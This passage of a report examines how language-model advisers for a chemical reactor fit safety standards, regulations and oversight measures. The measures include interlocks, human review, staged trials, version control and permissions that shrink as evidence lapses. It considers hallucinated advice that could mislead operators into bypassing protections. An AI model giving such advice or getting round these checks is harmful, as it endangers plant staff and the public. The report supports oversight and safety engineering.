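A simulator could run 6,600 one-minute trials in under five days. The adviser in the earlier example, which makes one hazardous recommendation in 200, would still fail by a wide margin.

These figures also depend on the operator's review. If operators stop only half of the hazardous recommendations, the limit with the feed cut tightens to about one in 11,000. The calculation is invalid if false advice persuades someone to bypass a protection. Even though the plant claims no benefit from the adviser, it must therefore show that the adviser rarely misleads operators and does not overload the protections.

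### What IEC 61508 requires

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as the reactor's safety instrumented system. It covers safety work throughout the equipment's life. Engineers analyse the hazards, decide how much risk each safety function must remove, and assign the function a safety integrity level. They then design and validate it and control every later change.

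BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft scope of the software part of the standard's next edition, lists the main requirements for programmers. They must specify each software safety function, use stricter development techniques as the required integrity rises, and provide the information needed to validate the system. Separate requirements apply to software tools and to anyone who modifies the software.

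The rule that cuts the reactor's feed at 98 °C is well suited to these demands. An engineer writes down the temperature and the response time, and a programmer turns them into a few lines of logic. Tests can cover a reading just below the limit, one just above it and a failed sensor. A reviewer can trace every line back to the requirement.

Nobody can do the same with a language model. Its developers did not specify what it should write for each state of the reactor, and no separate part of the model contains the feed rule for a reviewer to inspect. Further training to correct one answer may change others. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists these difficulties for AI in general: no specification in advance, behaviour that engineers cannot separate into parts, limited test coverage, unpredictability, and drift over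 time.

Randomness is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. A plant can get nearly the same answer each time by running a fixed model on its own computers with the randomness switched off, but that answer could be wrong every time. The IET says that safety arguments traditionally rely on showing both that a system behaves deterministically and that its behaviour is safe. Repeatable output helps to show only that the system is deterministic.

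A low measured error rate would not be enough to comply, either. Failure probabilities work well for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, but the standard treats mistakes in specification or design as systematic failures and relies on disciplined development to prevent them. Hallucinations are much closer to systematic failures because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A second copy given the same prompt may well make the same error, so it is a less dependable backup than a second relay. According to Zhang, the validation of conventional factory systems under IEC 61508 is established, while the verification of agents remains an open research problem.

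The standard also gives little guidance on operator authority. BSI's draft scope for the next edition's general requirements allows for a person to be part of a safety-related system but does not cover human factors in detail. In IEC (2026), the new human factors requirements apply only to hazard and risk analysis. A plant could therefore follow the standard and still have to decide for itself how often crews should practise without the adviser.

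### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report on AI in safety functions, so it gives information and sets no requirements. Its example of a classification scheme sorts AI first by how it is used. The reactor examples below are illustrative:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make automatic decisions | A model decides when to cut the feed in an emergency |
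| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automatic decisions | A model looks for faults in the safety system's sensor |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can make automatic decisions | A language model drafts the interlock's logic |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that cannot | A language model drafts a diagnostic display for the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The adviser proposes setpoints |
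| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | An office assistant summarises old shift reports |

The scheme also puts each technology in one of three classes. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods to compensate. Class III technology has no known methods that would reduce its risk enough. The working group considered deep-learning models more likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary software that runs them can be in Class I. A large language model that gives open-ended advice seems to belong in Class III.

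For Class III, the report gives no suitable set of methods at any level from A1 to C. The usual principles of risk reduction apply only at level D, so suppliers have a strong reason to present a read-only adviser as level D, on the grounds that it has no electronic connection to the protections. But read-only access does not put the adviser in level D, because the adviser can still change how often a safety system has to act, through the operator. The report gives an AI technique with that effect as its example of level C.

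In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, who work at a German institute for occupational safety, criticised a draft of the scheme because its usage levels ignore the risk of the whole system. An adviser for a warm-water tank and one for a reactor that can run away would both be at level C. They also noted that the classes depend on compliance with safety standards, which had not yet addressed AI, and not on features of the technology. Class III is therefore better evidence that engineers lack an accepted method than that a particular system is dangerous.

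ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, AI used to develop them, and conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI. The last category could include the automatic feed cut. The third part, which will give examples, was still a committee draft at its latest recorded stage. The comment period on that draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

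The delay also affects IEC 61508, because the third edition's draft scope allows Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. Voting on the general part of that edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies. The new edition should give suppliers of simpler machine-learning systems a route to compliance, but the draft scope of its general part offers none for Class III.

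### The guidance from nine agencies

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control because the models can invent plausible information. This was a clearer position than the standards bodies had taken. The nine agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

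This wording does not rule out the reactor adviser, since the operator makes the decision. The same guidance allows AI recommendations that support operators' decisions, though it mainly concerns predictive models. However, the agencies say they worry that hallucinations would give operators false information for their decisions, and this applies to advice as much as to automatic action. A plant that relies on the distinction between advising and deciding should therefore have evidence that its operators make the decisions themselves.

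Several of the recommendations would improve the adviser's safety case:

- Human intervention points. Where AI actively changes control logic, the plant should use safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to bring a person in. At the reactor, a disagreement between the valve position and the coolant flow could stop an agent's change until the operator has looked at it.
- Fallback to conventional control. The plant should set thresholds at which it returns to systems without AI, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI.
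- One-way data. The plant should preferably send data out to the AI instead of giving the AI lasting access to the control network.
- Contracts. Suppliers should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and the plant should control when AI features are on.
- Separate records. Logs should identify the AI's actions separately from those of people and other machines.

One-way data can be out of date during a fast fault. If the plant sends readings out once a minute, the adviser could be working with a temperature that is already 1 °C too low. The delay is harmless when engineers investigate last week's trip, but it uses up much of the time available to respond to a fault at the reactor.

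In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) asks for a human in the loop for critical decisions. Yet the guidance warns that reliance on AI can reduce oversight and situation awareness and erode manual skills. The safeguard therefore depends on abilities that the AI may weaken. The agencies suggest training crews to check AI output against other sensors, or against what they can see and hear at the equipment. They also say that human oversight helps keep people trained, but this is doubtful if people only approve proposals they did not work out themselves.

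Besides human review, the guidance relies on thresholds and fallback controls, which can work even when an operator misses an error. But it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and no schedule for practice without AI. The plant has to set both in its own safety case. It can also ignore the guidance entirely, since the agencies state that following it is voluntary.

### European law

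The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it may not cover the reactor because its list of high-risk uses does not include chemical production. The list does include AI systems that serve as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Act could cover an agent at a gas power plant if the agent counts as a safety component. The definition includes components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. A supplier might argue that an assistant with read-only access endangers nobody, but that depends on whether its false advice could lead an operator to do something dangerous. A plant has to answer the same question before it can call an agent with no safety credit harmless.

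Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 14 requires that those people can understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls "automation bias" and mentions particularly for systems that recommend decisions. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

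Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. The physicians in the Pakistani trial described earlier had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, and those who received flawed advice still scored much lower. A supplier might try to meet this requirement with a slide in a training course, but trials with planted errors would be better evidence because they show whether operators catch mistakes. A stop button is also less useful with an adviser than with a robot, because stopping the advice does not stop a reactor from heating up.

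Suppliers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure generally assess their own compliance without involving an outside body. They must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification, which may include replacing the language model.

These obligations are not yet in force. Amendments have postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so an agent that a power plant buys in early 2027 could stay outside them for some time.

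The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It treats software as a possible safety component and requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is unclear how far this requirement covers a model that no longer changes after training. The regulation also deals more with machines, such as the reactor's mixer and pumps, than with the chemistry inside the vessel. An adviser that only writes text for operators would probably fall outside it, unless its supplier sold it as a safety component.

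### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have published principles for AI, but the main documents do not set licensing requirements for language-model agents. The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan sorts uses of AI into four levels by the machine's role in decisions. At level 1 the machine assists a person's decision, and at level 2 it contributes more heavily. At level 3 the machine decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides without human intervention.

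The reactor adviser would be at level 1 or 2. These levels describe the intended arrangement, which may differ from practice. An operator who has 70 seconds to consider each proposal and accepts nearly all of them is formally at level 2, but the machine may effectively be making the decisions.

In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications. They recommend weighing the consequences of an AI system's failure together with its degree of autonomy. Under this approach, an AI adviser for a reactor would need stronger justification than one for an office heating system, which answers one criticism of TR 5469.

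Older rules may restrict agents more than the new principles do. US regulations have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, and have required an operator's knowledge and consent before anyone uses other equipment that could affect the reactor's power. An agent that operated such equipment by itself would conflict with this rule, but one that only gave advice would not. In Britain, nuclear site licence conditions require the holder to produce safety cases and to control modifications according to their safety significance. An agent would have to go through these processes even if the regulator never wrote a rule about language models.

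### Staged trials

CISA recommends that plants test AI on dedicated test equipment first, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in the working plant. Most agents have not reached that last stage. In the survey that Zhang cites, 75 percent of industrial agent systems were at technology readiness levels 4 to 6, which range from laboratory tests to demonstrations in a realistic setting.

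For the reactor adviser, a plant could use these stages:

1. Engineers replay recorded and simulated faults to the adviser and check its proposals.
2. Crews use it on a simulator, where some of its advice is deliberately wrong.
3. The adviser runs on live data in "shadow mode", in which engineers see its proposals but operators do not.
4. One crew uses it on day shifts with an engineer present.
5. All crews use it, with regular drills without it.

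Each stage can reveal problems that the earlier ones miss. Replayed data may be cleaner than live data, so shadow mode is likely to expose queries that time out and mislabeled sensors. But shadow mode provides no evidence about over-reliance, because the operators never see the advice. The fourth stage can provide that evidence, although operators will probably check the advice more carefully than usual while an engineer is watching.

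Live trials provide limited evidence about how an adviser handles abnormal events because such events are rare. The illustrative plant has 20 a year, so a six-month shadow trial would include about ten. If the adviser handled all ten correctly, the plant could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the adviser's failure rate in such events is below about 26 percent. Live trials are useful for checking connections and data, but most of the evidence about emergencies has to come from the simulator.

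### Changing the model

An agent can change after it has passed every trial. Vyas and colleagues note that the provider of an online model may alter it without notice, while a model on the plant's own computers changes only when the plant updates it. They recommend fixing the model version and recording it with every decision. IET applies the same principle, configuration management, to data, external software libraries and development tools. At the reactor, the version record should also cover the prompt, the retrieved documents, the validator and the digital twin, because a change to any of them can change the advice or how it is handled.

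Vyas and colleagues propose replaying a set of recorded faults before an update and accepting the new version based on the validator's verdicts, not on how closely its text matches earlier answers. Text similarity is an unreliable test because differently worded commands can have the same effect, as "cut the feed to 7" and "reduce the feed by 3" do when the feed is 10. Nearly identical commands can also have very different effects. Writing "set the feed to 17" instead of "set the feed to 7" could be disastrous.

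If the set contains 300 independent faults and the new version passes all of them, its failure rate on faults of that kind is probably below 1 percent. The result becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting the prompt until the system passes the same 300. A plant could prevent this by keeping some faults hidden from the developers and replacing them regularly.

An update can also invalidate the evidence about operators, because they may check a more accurate model less carefully. The plant should therefore repeat some of the simulator trials with crews after a major update, even one that clearly improves the model.

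For each proposal, Vyas and colleagues also want a record of the information the agent retrieved, the validator's verdict and the outcome. An investigator could then learn things that are missing from the control system's own log, such as that the agent never received the valve position.

### Permissions that depend on current evidence

A safety case can become outdated between reviews even if nobody changes the model, for example because the reactor wall fouls, sensors drift or crews miss drills. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that adjusts an agent's permissions as the evidence supporting them changes. The people in charge set the maximum authority the agent can have.

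A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X_t)

where X_t is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test of the digital twin might be valid for 30 days, but apply only while the wall performs at 70 percent or more of its clean level. If fouling reduces the wall to 60 percent on day 12, the test is still valid but no longer applicable. The software could then stop an agent from changing setpoints after approval and let it only make proposals. A new test of the twin would restore the permission.

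Shajari's design also handles approvals that go out of date, by numbering each state of the agent's authority. In Shajari's example, a trading agent receives permission for an order under number 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the number becomes 42. The software at the final step rejects the order because it was approved under the old number. At the reactor, the same check could block a queued feed change if the twin had stopped matching the plant after the operator approved the change.

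The approach could cover the operators' readiness as well as the agent's. If a crew has not completed a drill without the agent in the past three months, the software could withdraw the agent's write access on that crew's shifts. Managers would then have a reason to keep running the drills, because they would lose some of the benefit of automation if a crew missed one.

Shajari tested the proposal only in controlled trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests covered rules for reducing and restoring authority and for rejecting outdated actions, but Shajari does not claim they show that the method would prevent harm in other fields. The software can respond only to changes that it can observe and that somebody has linked to the evidence, so a new contaminant could make the twin wrong without affecting any listed condition.

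Removing a permission can itself cause trouble. If the software withdraws the adviser at 86.5 °C because a drill expired at midnight, the operator loses help in the middle of a fault for an unrelated reason. Such withdrawals should wait until the plant is stable. But if the adviser has lost its readings, the software should remove its advice from the screen at once, show the operator the reason, and leave the automatic feed cut in place.
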